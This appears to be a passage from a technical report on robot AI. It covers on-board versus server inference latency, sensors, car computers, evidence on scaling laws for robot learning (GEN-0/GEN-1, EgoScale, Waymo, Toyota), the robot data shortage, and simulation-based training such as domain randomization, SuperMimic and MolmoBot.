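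*LiteVLA-H* (2026) uses one model both to steer a drone and to describe the scene. On the drone's Jetson AGX Orin, the model produces a steering command in 51 milliseconds and a description in about 150 to 165. It spends 48 of the 51 milliseconds reading the image and instruction before it produces any output, so shortening the output further would hardly reduce the steering delay.

Shorter number formats also save memory and time. At 4 bits, the 3-billion-parameter example shrinks to 1.5 gigabytes, and one pass takes at least 5.5 milliseconds instead of 22. The measured gains are smaller because the other work doesn't shrink. Xu and colleagues found that 8-bit and 4-bit formats made the two tuned models 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. They also compared the resulting movements with those of the 16-bit version, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when the directions match perfectly. The 8-bit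 movements scored at least 0.998 and the 4-bit ones at least 0.93. Even if the movements differ little on average, a difference could still matter when the gripper closes.

### Predicting many movements at once

When a robot carries out one list of movements while computing the next, joining the two lists is difficult. The old list might take the arm over an obstacle and the new one under it, so a sudden switch would make the arm jerk.

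Black and colleagues solved this with real-time chunking. If the controller takes a new target every Δt seconds and the model needs δ seconds to generate a list of movements, the delay is d = ⌊δ/Δt⌋ steps. At 50 targets a second, a model that needs 100 milliseconds has a delay of 5 steps. The first five movements of the new list will be out of date before the list is ready, so the method sets them to the movements the robot will already be making from the old list. It then generates the rest to fit, much as photo software fills a hole in a picture. The remaining movements in the old list also influence the new one, but those further ahead have less weight.

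The method requires

d ≤ s ≤ H − d,

where H is the length of the list and s is the number of movements that the robot makes between one computation and the next. The delay can therefore be at most half the list, or 0.5 seconds for 50 movements at 50 a second. In tests with π0.5, robots could light a match even with delays of more than 300 milliseconds. They also completed the same motion 20% faster than when they stopped to compute each list.

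A robot can move smoothly and still react slowly, as *FASTER* (2026) points out. If a robot takes new images every 25 movements, or 0.5 seconds, and needs another 100 milliseconds to respond, it will take about 0.6 seconds to react to something that happens just after an image. A falling glass would hit the floor before then. Planning a longer list of movements at a time keeps motion smooth despite slow hardware, which works well when the scene stays still. This is one reason robots look better at folding laundry than at catching things.

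### Running the model somewhere else

Many robots send their images to a server, which returns a list of movements. *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving* (2026) divides the delay into the time spent sending the observation, running the model, and returning the movements. If the robot finishes its current movements before the new ones arrive, it stops or moves jerkily.

On a good network, a server should win easily. Jiang and colleagues calculated the total delay for π0 on a B100 over different connections.

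| Where π0 runs | Connection | Calculated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor | none | 53 ms |
| B100 nearby | fast Ethernet cable | 3 ms |
| B100 nearby | Wi-Fi 7 | 8 ms |
| B100 nearby | 5G | 28 ms |
| B100 nearby | 4G | 73 ms |
| B100 in a distant data center | 4G | 273 ms |

Measured networks have been slower. Black and colleagues cite 13 milliseconds over a cable in perfect conditions. In real-robot trials, *When to Switch* (2026) reports network delays of 49 to 75 milliseconds. *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (2026) reports an average of 87 milliseconds, mostly from sending images. The delays in the last two papers are all longer than the 44 milliseconds a T5000 takes to run the tuned π0.5, so a robot with a good on-board computer may gain no speed from using a server for a model of that size.

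Servers have a stronger advantage with large models. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a B100 could run an 81-billion-parameter version of π0 almost ten times a second, while Thor could run a 17-billion-parameter version only twice a second. A server can also batch requests from many robots. Splitting one model between the server and the robot works less well, because the server has to send the key-value cache to the action expert on the robot, which takes 44 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 over 5G.

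Balance control stays on the robot even when other models run remotely. *Pixel* (2026) describes a mobile robot that carries a laptop with an RTX 5090. Its vision-language-action model (VLA) can run on the laptop or on a remote server, but the program that controls the body always runs on the robot. If the connection to the server fails, such a robot may be unable to select its next action, but it can still keep its balance.

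### Cameras, lidar and touch

Sensors produce much more data than the models use. The table gives raw data rates for typical examples.

| Sensor | Example | Data rate | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 1920 × 1080 pixels, 30 color images a second | 187 MB/s | color, shape, writing |
| Lidar | 1 million points a second, 16 bytes each | 16 MB/s | direct measurements of distance |
| Touch | ten fingertips, 100 points each, 1,000 two-byte readings a second | 2 MB/s | force, contact, slipping |

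Getting this data into the computer is easy. According to Pathak, a T5000 can take input from 20 cameras over Ethernet. Twenty of the cameras in the table would use less than a third of the combined capacity of its four 25-gigabit ports and under 2% of its memory bandwidth.

Understanding the data is harder. π0 shrinks each image to 224 × 224 pixels, which is 2.4% of the pixels in the example. With the same number of pixels per token, the full-resolution image would become about 10,600 tokens. The model's 2-billion-parameter language part alone would need at least 164 milliseconds of arithmetic on a T5000 to process them. A sharper camera would therefore help such a robot little without a faster computer or a model that can process only part of the image in detail.

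A camera's position can matter more than its resolution. Figure put cameras in its robot's palms because the hand often hides an object from the cameras in the head. It also added fingertip sensors that can detect a force of 3 grams, about the weight of a paperclip. Using both, the robot picked a single pill out of a box and pushed exactly 5 milliliters from a syringe. The touch sensors help with the syringe because a camera cannot easily measure how hard a finger is pressing on the plunger. Figure's videos of these tasks are evidence that touch makes them possible, but Figure did not give success rates, so the videos don't show how reliably the robot does them.

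Lidar measures distance by timing the return of a laser pulse. It works in the dark and needs no model to estimate depth, but it cannot read a label and often has trouble with glass. The 64-laser units on early self-driving cars cost about $75,000, but in late 2024 the Chinese manufacturer Hesai said that its next model for cars would cost less than $200. Mass production for phones had already cut the price of basic camera modules to a few dollars. Touch sensors have no comparable market, although some designs are cheap to make. Facebook researchers estimated in 2020 that their DIGIT fingertip sensor would cost about $15 in batches of 1,000. Fingertip sensors also wear out in a way that cameras do not.

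### Car computers

Cars are the most mature case of large-scale AI on board a machine, and driverless taxis already carry paying passengers. A car has room for a big computer and the means to cool it. Running a T5000 at full power for eight hours would use less than 2% of a 60-kilowatt-hour car battery. The model also controls fewer things, mainly steering, acceleration and braking, while Helix controlled 35 degrees of freedom. But a car at 108 kilometers an hour travels 3 meters in 100 milliseconds, so delays matter at least as much as they do for a robot arm.

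Car makers had to deal early with computer failure. Tesla's 2019 driving computer had two identical chips so that one could take over if the other failed. Robots now use some of the technology developed for cars. Jetson can run language models with software that NVIDIA first tuned for vehicles. Pathak explains that NVIDIA designed the hardware of IGX Thor, an industrial version of the module, to meet ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles. A separate section of the chip, with its own clock, power supply and memory, can stop the machine if the main processor fails. Stopping is usually safe for a car, but a humanoid that cuts power to its motors falls down and could spill what it is carrying, such as a pan of hot oil.

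## Do robots improve predictably with more data and compute?

Robot models improve with more training data, and in several large studies the improvement follows a smooth curve. But most of those curves show how accurately a model predicts recorded movements, not how often a robot succeeds. There is very little evidence on how extra compute alone affects success.

### What a robot scaling law has to predict

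A scaling law for a language model predicts its error in guessing the next token, which developers can measure cheaply on millions of examples. The buyer of a robot wants to know how often it will finish the job. A law for that could have the form

failure rate = (A/D)^α + E,

where D is the amount of training data, A and α are constants fitted to experiments, and E is the failure rate that remains however much data the developer adds. Researchers use the same formula with model size or compute in place of D.

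Failure rates take a lot of work to measure. A robot that succeeds half the time can easily score anywhere from 36% to 64% in 50 trials, so detecting an improvement of a few points takes hundreds of trials, and someone has to put the objects back after each one. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 trials without a single failure.

Many researchers therefore measure prediction error, which doesn't require running a robot. They hold back some recordings, have the model predict the movements from the images, and average the squared differences between the predicted and recorded movements. But a good movement can get a bad score, for example when the model predicts a path to the left of an obstacle and the person in the recording went right. A tiny error as the fingers close on a card may also matter more than a large one while the arm crosses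 the table. And a working robot has to recover from its own mistakes, which the recordings don't contain. In a *closed-loop* test, the model is in control and its actions affect what happens next.

### The evidence up to 2024

*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) searched 327 papers for experiments that varied data, model size or compute and reported success rates. Only 13% of the papers had any. Some of those papers covered many tasks, so the search produced 424 series of measurements. The study fitted the formula above to each series with at least three points. The average α was 0.276 for data, 0.246 for model size and 0.141 for compute. All the compute results came from one paper.

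With exponents this small, making robots reliable takes a lot of data. Cutting failures by a factor of k takes k^(1/α) times as much data, even if E is zero.

| Tasks | Average α | Data needed to halve failures | Data needed to cut failures tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar from training | 0.389 | 6 times | 370 times |
| All | 0.276 | 12 times | 4,200 times |
| New to the model | 0.155 | 88 times | 2.8 million times |

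The best success rate in each series averaged 67%, so a tenfold cut in failures would bring a typical robot to about 97%.

These estimates are rough. In the typical series, the largest dataset was only ten times the smallest. Power laws fitted much better than straight lines, but many series had only a few points. The formula has three adjustable constants, so it can often pass exactly through three points, and a good fit is weak evidence. Sartor and Thompson also concluded that robots improve faster with scale than language models do, but they compared robots' failure rates with language models' prediction errors, which need not fall at the same pace.

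The difference between familiar and new tasks is probably the most useful result, because the two confidence intervals do not overlap. It also fits an experiment cited in the meta-analysis, in which Lin and colleagues found that a robot's performance rose steeply with the number of different objects and environments in its training data, while the number of demonstrations mattered less. If so, hours are an incomplete measure of a dataset's size.

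### GEN-0 and GEN-1

The robotics company Generalist has since trained models on far more data. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes a training set of 270,000 hours of object handling recorded in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company later said that the recordings came from people wearing low-cost devices and that the first stage of training used no robot data.

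Generalist compared the prediction error of models of different sizes on a long task excluded from their training. The model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving with more training, which Generalist calls ossification, while models with 6 and 7 billion parameters kept improving. Generalist describes this change as a "phase transition", but the threshold could be anywhere between 1 and 6 billion parameters on this evidence. If the threshold is real, it is a problem for cheap robot computers, because larger models take longer to read from memory. At 16 bits per parameter, a Jetson T5000 needs at least 44 milliseconds to read a 6-billion-parameter model once, compared with 7 milliseconds for a 1-billion-parameter model.

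For the larger models, the error after further training on particular tasks followed

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α,

where D is the number of recorded movement sequences used in the first stage and D_c is a constant. The formula has no floor, so it cannot hold forever. People don't do a task in exactly the same way every time, and some prediction error will always remain.

Generalist also tested the models on real robots, without telling the evaluators which model they were watching. When the models had only 5.6 hours of data on the task itself, more data in the first stage raised their average success rate. The best models also had over 550 hours of task data, and reached 99% in some cases. These tests are better evidence than prediction error alone, but the published law still predicts errors in movement, with no way to convert them into success rates.

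GEN-1 followed in April 2026, with over 500,000 hours of data. Across three tasks, Generalist reports an average success rate of 99%, up from 64% for GEN-0.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

More data probably explains little of the improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1. With the average exponent from the meta-analysis, 1.9 times as much data would cut failures from 36% to about 30%, but GEN-1 cut them to 1%. Generalist also used more compute, improved the first stage of training, added reinforcement learning and human guidance, and changed how the model runs on the robot. It did not publish the effect of each change. GEN-1 is therefore weak evidence for a scaling law, though it is good evidence that robots can learn a few tasks to a high standard from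 about an hour of robot data each.

Generalist also filmed long runs without a failure, including 86 folded T-shirts and more than 1,800 packed blocks. If these runs were random samples, we could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 3.4% for shirts and 0.2% for blocks. But a company can choose which runs to publish, and Generalist acknowledges that some tasks it tried did not reach 99% success.

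Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, measures how little extra data a model needs. After more than eight months of training, GEN-1.5 could watch a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds and attempt the task with no further training. It succeeded 59% of the time on ten short, simple tasks, such as opening a jar. Ten training steps on five minutes of demonstrations raised that to 83%. GEN-1.5's prediction error fell throughout the initial training, but engineers changed the model's design along the way, so the improvement reflects both scale and better methods.

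All of these results come from the company that sells the models. Its GEN-0 chart shows compute only as a fraction of what the largest model used, so outsiders cannot tell how much another 10^23 operations would improve success.

### Video of human hands

In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), mostly from NVIDIA, tested human video more systematically. They trained the same model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. Software estimated wrist and finger positions and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom. The model learned to predict those angles and the movement of the wrist.

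Its prediction error on new videos fell almost exactly in line with

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D.

The paper defines D as the number of hours, but the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours. It makes sense if D is in thousands of hours, with the error falling from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000. Even then, the error would reach zero at roughly 3 million hours, so the trend has to flatten before that point.

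The team then gave each model a small number of robot demonstrations, usually 100 per task, and tested it on five tasks, including separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. The average score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. The score includes partial credit, such as 0.4 for picking up the tongs in a fruit-moving task, so 0.71 does not mean that the robot finished its task 71% of the time.

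The scores rose with every increase in data, and Zheng and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau. They did not extrapolate, which was sensible because two simple curves through the first and last scores can give very different forecasts.

| Assumption | Score at 4,000 hours | Video needed for a score of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling of data adds the same number of points | 0.49 | about 155,000 hours |
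| Each doubling removes the same percentage of what is missing | 0.53 | about 1.9 billion hours |

At 4,000 hours the curves are only about four points apart, roughly the sampling error with 100 trials. A company could collect enough video in a few months if the first curve holds, but would need over 200,000 years of footage if the second does. A trend can look very regular over the measured range and still not show how much data is needed.

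Zheng and colleagues kept model size fixed, so their results do not show how data and model size interact. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that the gains may depend on the robot hand's close similarity to a human hand. But some of the benefit carried over to a three-fingered hand with 7 degrees of freedom, where human video raised success on two tasks by more than 30 percentage points.

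The video also did not remove the need for robot data. In a separate test, the model had to learn a new task from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. It failed unless it had first trained on a bridging dataset of about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tasks in front of the same cameras. With that training, it folded a shirt in 88% of attempts and unscrewed bottles in 55%.

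### Driving

Cars offer a cleaner test, because companies already have huge amounts of driving data and good simulators. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes 84 models trained at Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The models receive the positions of nearby road users, the road layout and the state of the traffic lights, but not camera images, and predict how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds.

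Prediction error fell with training compute C as

L(C) = aC^b + L∞,

where b is negative and L∞ is a floor. The curve was already bending toward the floor. That could mean that traffic is partly unpredictable, or that the models needed more varied data or richer inputs.

The researchers then had versions of the models drive a simulated car. A 30-second scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell smoothly as training compute rose. Of the studies here, this one comes closest to a scaling law for success, because the models share a design and differ only in scale. But the failure count combines crashes with overly cautious driving, and the paper has no results from real roads. Baniodeh and colleagues also warn that their range of compute, a factor of somewhat over 100, is too narrow to establish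 a power law for failures.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), a smaller academic study, found a similar pattern, with collisions and other errors in simulation falling as data increased and then leveling off after about 20,000 scenes. Waymo's models were still improving with a dataset of almost 60 million half-minute segments, so the early plateau probably reflects the model or the simulator more than any limit to what models can learn from driving data.

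Waymo's results also suggest that good driving models can be small. For the same training compute, the best driving model was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model. With ten times the compute, it was best to make the model 4.3 times as large and train it on 2.8 times as many examples. A car maker could use a data center to improve a model that still fits in the car. This seems to conflict with GEN-0's results, in which small models stopped learning. One likely reason is that Waymo's models are given a list of objects, while a manipulation model has to find the objects in its camera images.

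### Toyota's blind trials

Toyota Research Institute tested whether training a robot on many tasks helps, compared with training it only on the task it has to do. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) describes models trained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including more than 500 tasks that the institute recorded itself. The institute compared these with single-task models in 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. In the real-robot trials, evaluators did not know which model they were testing, the order was random, and an overlay on the camera image helped them put every object back in the same place.

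The pretrained models did better overall after further training on the task. In simulation, they needed less than 30% of the task data to match a model trained from scratch. On a real robot that had to set a breakfast table, a pretrained model given 15% of the task data beat the single-task model given all of it.

The advantage was less consistent on individual tasks. Five of the real tasks, such as cutting an apple into slices or installing a bicycle brake rotor, were long, difficult and new to the pretrained model. The pretrained model had a clearly higher success rate on two of them, although it got further through the steps on four. Without the extra training, pretrained models were no better than single-task ones overall, and on real robots under normal conditions they were worse.

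Pretraining helped more when conditions changed. In simulation, the pretrained models clearly beat the single-task ones on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 when the researchers altered the scene.

The institute also varied the amount of pretraining data, using data from a quarter, half or all of its own tasks and then adding public robot data. When there was little data on the new task, each addition improved the result. These tests ran only in simulation and measured partial progress rather than success rates, which were too low to compare. The institute did not vary model size, and its error estimates leave out random variation between training runs. Like Generalist, NVIDIA and Waymo, it tested models it had built itself, but its blind trials make the results harder to dismiss.

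### One percent of frontier compute

Robot developers have not used as much compute as they can get, although one might expect them to if robots improve with scale. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of 26 manipulation models and found that by August 2025 the largest typically used about 1% as much as the largest AI models in other fields. Uncertainty in the robot trend alone means the figure could be anywhere from 0.3% to 5%. Training compute for the largest models in both groups has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2018, so robots have not been catching up.

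| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 100% |
| Cosmos-Predict1 7B, adapted to control a robot (June 2025) | 1.4 × 10^24 | 0.3% |
| GR00T N1.5 (June 2025) | 5.8 × 10^23 | 0.1% |
| π0.5 (April 2025) | 6.1 × 10^22 | 0.01% |

Even these figures overstate robot-specific training compute, because Epoch counts all the compute used to train any parameters that affect the robot's actions, including those from the original language or image model. The robot-specific part of GR00T N1.5's training took only about 10^23 operations.

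Newer specialized models do not seem to have closed the gap. NVIDIA trained EgoScale on 256 Blackwell GPUs. Even a month at the B200's full 16-bit speed would come to only 1.5 × 10^24 operations, or 0.3% of Grok 4's total. π0.7 started from a version of Gemma 3 that Google trained on about 4 trillion tokens. That training takes roughly 10^23 operations by the usual rule of six per parameter per token. Physical Intelligence's own training adds to that, but the total would have to be 50 times Gemma's to reach 1% of Grok 4's.

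GPT-6 Astra is the exception. It can choose gripper positions itself, so under Epoch's rule it counts as a manipulation model with a frontier model's compute. Google's PaLM-SayCan was a similar outlier in 2022 because it used a large language model to plan. Both show that developers can apply frontier compute to robots by using a model trained for something else, but not that anyone has found a way to use that much compute to train robots to move.

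Lack of access to compute is an unlikely explanation, since Google and NVIDIA build robot models and have enormous numbers of chips. Epoch AI concludes that data is a key constraint and that hardware may be another. It bases this judgment on conversations with robotics experts and public commentary, not on measurements.

A training run's compute depends on the size of the model and the amount of data. A robot's model must be small enough to respond in time, and its training data is limited to the recordings available. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on 1,700 hours of recordings, with ten observations a second and 800 tokens per observation, would take about 9 × 10^20 operations for one pass through the data. Matching the compute used to train Grok 4 would require repeating the recordings more than 500,000 times, and the model would have memorized them long before then.

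Faster chips would do little for that developer, but more data could help quickly. Epoch calls the unused capacity a possible "compute overhang", which could produce rapid gains once the other limits ease.

### The 100,000-year data gap

To measure the shortage, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in a 2025 article in *Science Robotics* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. The table compares this with the datasets above, counting 24 hours of recordings as a day.

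| Dataset | Hours | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota Research Institute's demonstrations | 1,700 | 10 weeks |
| EgoScale's human video | 20,854 | 2.4 years |
| GEN-0's recordings | 270,000 | 31 years |
| Waymo's driving data | 447,000 | 51 years |
| GEN-1's recordings | over 500,000 | over 57 years |
| Text for a large language model | about 880 million | 100,000 years |

In November 2025 Generalist said that robotics was "no longer limited by data" and that the company was adding over 10,000 hours of data a week. Reaching 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years at that rate, or 11 years if the dataset doubled every year instead.

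The figure of 100,000 years is a poor estimate of how much data robots need, because an hour of handling objects is not equivalent to an hour of reading. Video contains far more raw data per hour than text, and robots do not have to learn history or law from their own recordings. A five-year-old has been awake for only about 22,000 hours, roughly the length of EgoScale's dataset, and can already handle most household objects. The figure is more useful as a warning that robots may not repeat the rise of language models, whose developers found most of their data already written.

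### Touch

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, thinks much of the new data is the wrong kind. In the 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and that people with numbed fingertips struggle to light a match even though they can see it. Video shows where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed or when something began to slip. On this view, more video would still leave out the touch signals the hand was responding to.

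Robots have already done some tasks that this argument implies are difficult. π0.5 lit matches without touch sensors. EgoScale's robot separated single cards and operated a syringe using three cameras and the positions of its own joints. A model can often infer contact from camera images, for example when an object moves as a finger pushes it.

However, occasional success is a weaker standard than reliability. When EgoScale's robot failed at unscrewing bottles after one demonstration, the cause was usually an unstable grip once the cap came off, which touch could help a robot notice. Figure put force sensors in its robot's fingertips, which suggests that at least one developer found cameras insufficient. No study here compares the same model with and without touch as the amount of data grows, so it is hard to say whether touch would only speed up learning or make robots more reliable than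 video alone ever could.

### Where more data could come from

Human video is the easiest source of data to expand. *EgoDex* (2025) contributed 829 hours to NVIDIA's EgoScale, recorded with headsets that track each finger joint while people handle objects. *EgoDex* calls this method "passively scalable" because people can record while doing things they would do anyway. If a million people each recorded an hour a day, they would match Goldberg's 100,000 years in about two and a half years.

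Robots learn less from watching others do a task than from doing it themselves. Waymo tested this by training models only on the movements of other road users and having them predict the movements of Waymo's own car. Ten miles of observed driving were as useful for training as two to three miles of the car's own driving. The ratio could be quite different for robots that learn from watching human hands, since a human hand differs from a gripper far more than one car differs from another.

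Most VLAs reuse a general model, so they need robot data mainly to learn movements. Generalist instead trained GEN-1 from scratch on its own recordings. Another approach is simulation, which could turn spare compute into practice for robots.

Goldberg's answer is to use conventional methods to make a robot useful at one job, then collect data while it earns money. Waymo does this with cars, and Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, does it with parcel-sorting robots. Ten thousand robots working ten hours a day would take 24 years to collect 100,000 years of data, and a hundred thousand would take less than two and a half. Such a fleet would also record touch and force if its robots had the sensors. But parcel-sorting robots mostly record parcels, and if Lin and colleagues are right about the value of variety, a robot will learn very little about other tasks, such as folding a shirt,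 from even more parcel data.

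## Can simulation turn computing power into robot experience?

Simulation already turns computing power into experience for robots learning to walk. One desktop graphics card can train a humanoid's controller in 15 minutes. Simulated practice can now compete with recordings of real robots for teaching robots to pick up rigid objects. Extra computing power helps much less with cloth, food and tight-fitting parts, because developers cannot yet simulate them accurately.

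A simulated robot can practice faster than a real one, breaks nothing when it falls, and gets cheaper to run as GPUs improve. Developers simulate robots with either a physics simulator, which calculates motion from equations, or a world model, which predicts motion after training on video or other recordings.

### Physics simulation, step by step

Learning to walk by trial and error requires tens of millions of interactions, which would take a real robot months, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025). Engineers instead simulate the robot, specifying the mass of each part, the range of each joint and the strength of each motor. The simulator advances in steps of a few milliseconds. At each step, it calculates the forces from the motors, gravity and contact with the ground, then updates the position and speed of every part.

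Every few steps of the simulation, a neural network reads the robot's simulated sensors and sets new targets for its joints. The network earns points for doing what the engineers want, such as walking at the requested speed, and loses points for jerky movements. Reinforcement learning then makes the high-scoring movements more likely. A GPU can simulate thousands of these robots at once.

No simulator matches a real robot exactly, so developers give each simulated robot slightly different physics. This is *domain randomization*. Training looks for the parameters θ that maximize

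J(θ) = E[Σ γ^t r_t],

where r_t is the reward at step t, γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and E is the average over all the randomized versions of the physics. A controller that copes with a wide range of friction, weight and motor strength will probably cope with the real values too, as long as they fall within the range.

### OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand

The best-known early success was a five-fingered robot hand that learned, entirely in simulation, to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used an algorithm that started with one version of the physics and varied it over wider ranges as the controller improved. They did not try to match the simulated cube's physics to the real one.

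The team compared this method with hand-picked ranges on an easier task, turning a block to a requested position up to 50 times in a row. Both controllers trained for about two weeks. The controller trained with hand-picked ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. The one trained with widening ranges averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. A high score in simulation is therefore poor evidence that a controller will work on a real machine.

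The best controller for the cube trained for several months. It completed half of a scramble in 6 of 10 trials and a full scramble of 26 face turns in 2 of 10. It needed a cube with built-in sensors and never completed a full scramble with cameras alone. Epoch AI estimates that training took 8.6 × 10^20 operations, which one H100 could now do in about ten days at peak 16-bit speed.

### Walking in 15 minutes

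In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking controllers for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, on a single RTX 4090. The simulated robots crossed flat and rough ground while the program varied their mass, friction and motor response, delayed their commands, and pushed them every few seconds. The controllers then worked on the real robots. Four thousand simulated robots moving at real-life speed would collect 1,000 hours of practice in those 15 minutes.

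Fast training also helps because the first attempt often fails on the real machine, and engineers then have to find what the simulation got wrong, correct it and train again. Nearly every company that makes humanoids now teaches them to walk in simulation, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*. The robotics company Skild gave one controller the equivalent of 1,000 years of practice, and it could still control a four-legged robot after engineers sawed the robot's legs in half.

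Training a controller to copy a large library of human movements now takes far less compute than it used to. An earlier controller, SONIC, trained for a week on 128 GPUs. *SuperMimic* (Liao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that beat SONIC's score after three hours of training on one H100 GPU. In simulated tests, the new controller failed on 25 of 129,514 movements, while SONIC failed on 179.

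SuperMimic combines the two kinds of simulation. A physics simulator supplies examples, and a world model learns from them to predict the simulator's results more than ten times as fast as the simulator can compute them. The world model also lets the computer calculate how a small change in each joint target would change the score, rather than find good movements by trial and error. This reduced practice steps by a factor of about 64.

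GPU-hours fell about 7,200-fold in total. An H100 has at most 5.5 times the peak speed of one of SONIC's GPUs, so faster chips explain only a small part of the reduction. The remaining factor of 1,300 came from better methods and, to a lesser extent, a smaller dataset. At the 49% annual growth in computing per dollar that Epoch AI measured, hardware would take 18 years to improve by that factor of 1,300. Going from four GPUs to eight raised the standard method's final score only from 0.70 to 0.72, while SuperMimic reached 0.82 on one GPU.

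Training times are still falling. *BlinkMimic* (Chen, 2026) reached a score of 0.82 on the same 40 recordings in 3.4 minutes on an RTX 4090, compared with SuperMimic's 1.2 hours on an H100. Chen's result is for a simulated robot, while SuperMimic also worked on a real G1, which performed a skipping jump, a roll and two flips. However, SuperMimic has trained only on flat ground and without objects.

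### Grasping in 94,000 simulated scenes

*MolmoB0T* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes the strongest test of simulation for handling objects. Its model, MolmoBot, learned by imitation from examples that a program produced:

1. The program picks a simulated room, adds objects, and varies the lighting, surfaces, friction and camera positions.
2. It knows exactly where everything is. It goes through a list of possible grasps and discards any that would hit something or that the arm cannot reach.
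3. It carries out the best remaining grasp with small random errors added. If the object slips, it tries again, up to three times.
4. It saves the successful attempts, including their earlier mistakes, along with the camera images. MolmoBot learns to produce the same movements from the images alone.

Step 3 supplies the examples of recovery from mistakes that ordinary recordings mostly lack.

Ai2 produced 5,704 hours of data this way, while the largest open dataset of real robots has 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI. The work took about 6,500 A100 GPU-hours, so each GPU produced 53 minutes of data per hour. That is thousands of times less than in the walking example, because the program has to set up scenes, render images and discard failures. It is still about 2.6 times what Ai2 estimates a human operator can record in an hour, and each hour of data costs $2 to $5.

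MolmoBot then controlled a real arm without any training on real robot data. In 120 trials in a kitchen, a workroom, a bedroom and an office, it put the right object in the right place 79.2% of the time. It did much worse at opening doors with a larger robot, grasping the handle in four of nine trials and opening the door in two, although hardware faults contributed to the failures.

### With and without simulated data

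In the same trials, π0.5, which trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data, succeeded 39.2% of the time. Because MolmoBot differs from π0.5 in design as well as training data, Ai2 also used its simulated data to train a model with exactly the same design as π0, the predecessor of π0.5. This model succeeded 46.5% of the time and did clearly better than π0 itself.

Simulated data can therefore replace real data for this kind of task. But *MolmoB0T* attributes too much of MolmoBot's lead over π0.5 to data. The π0 copy and MolmoBot both learned from Ai2's simulated data, yet MolmoBot scored 33 points higher, so most of its 40-point lead over π0.5 probably came from its design and training. The copy led π0.5 by only 7 points, which could easily be chance with 120 trials each. The trials also tested only pick-and-place tasks, which make up most of MolmoBot's training but only part of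 what π0.5 can do.

Ai2 also tested π0.5 before and after extra training on the simulated data. Its average success rate rose from 10% to 36%, but these tests were in simulation, so some of the gain may only reflect familiarity with simulated images. None of the experiments tests whether adding simulated data to a fixed set of real recordings makes real robots succeed more often, which would be the most useful test for a developer who already has real data.

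More simulated data does not always help. In smaller experiments on picking up objects, Ai2 found that more demonstrations improved results on the real robot. More types of object improved results in simulation, but results on the real robot soon stopped improving. More rooms made little difference in either setting. Techno-Science's *Este robot aprendió en 150 000 mundos virtuales antes de actuar de verdad* reports that adding demonstrations eventually brought little improvement for a humanoid called FetchMan. After its developers added reinforcement learning in simulation, the real robot walked to an object and grasped it in 73.3% of attempts.

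### Why objects are harder than walking

A walking robot always has the same body, and usually only its feet touch anything. SuperMimic's world model stayed about as accurate when its library grew from 1 to 264 hours of movement, probably because every new recording gave it more evidence about the same body. But each new object a robot handles has its own shape, weight and surface.

Small errors in friction can decide whether a grasp works. Two fingers pressing on opposite sides of an object, each with force N, can hold it up if

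2μN ≥ mg,

where μ is the coefficient of friction, m is the object's mass and g is the strength of gravity. For a half-kilogram object and μ = 0.5, each finger must press with at least 4.9 newtons. If the real value of μ is 0.4, they need 6.1, and a grip that barely worked in simulation will drop the object. Randomizing friction teaches the robot to squeeze harder, which is fine for a wooden block but not for a ripe tomato.

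Soft materials are even harder to simulate. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid block, but a simulator may have to track thousands of points on a shirt. Ai2 left out cloth, rope, food, liquids and tasks such as pushing a peg into a hole because simulators handle them too poorly. A simulator that gets contact forces wrong will also produce the wrong readings for a touch sensor. MolmoBot uses only cameras and joint positions, not touch sensors.

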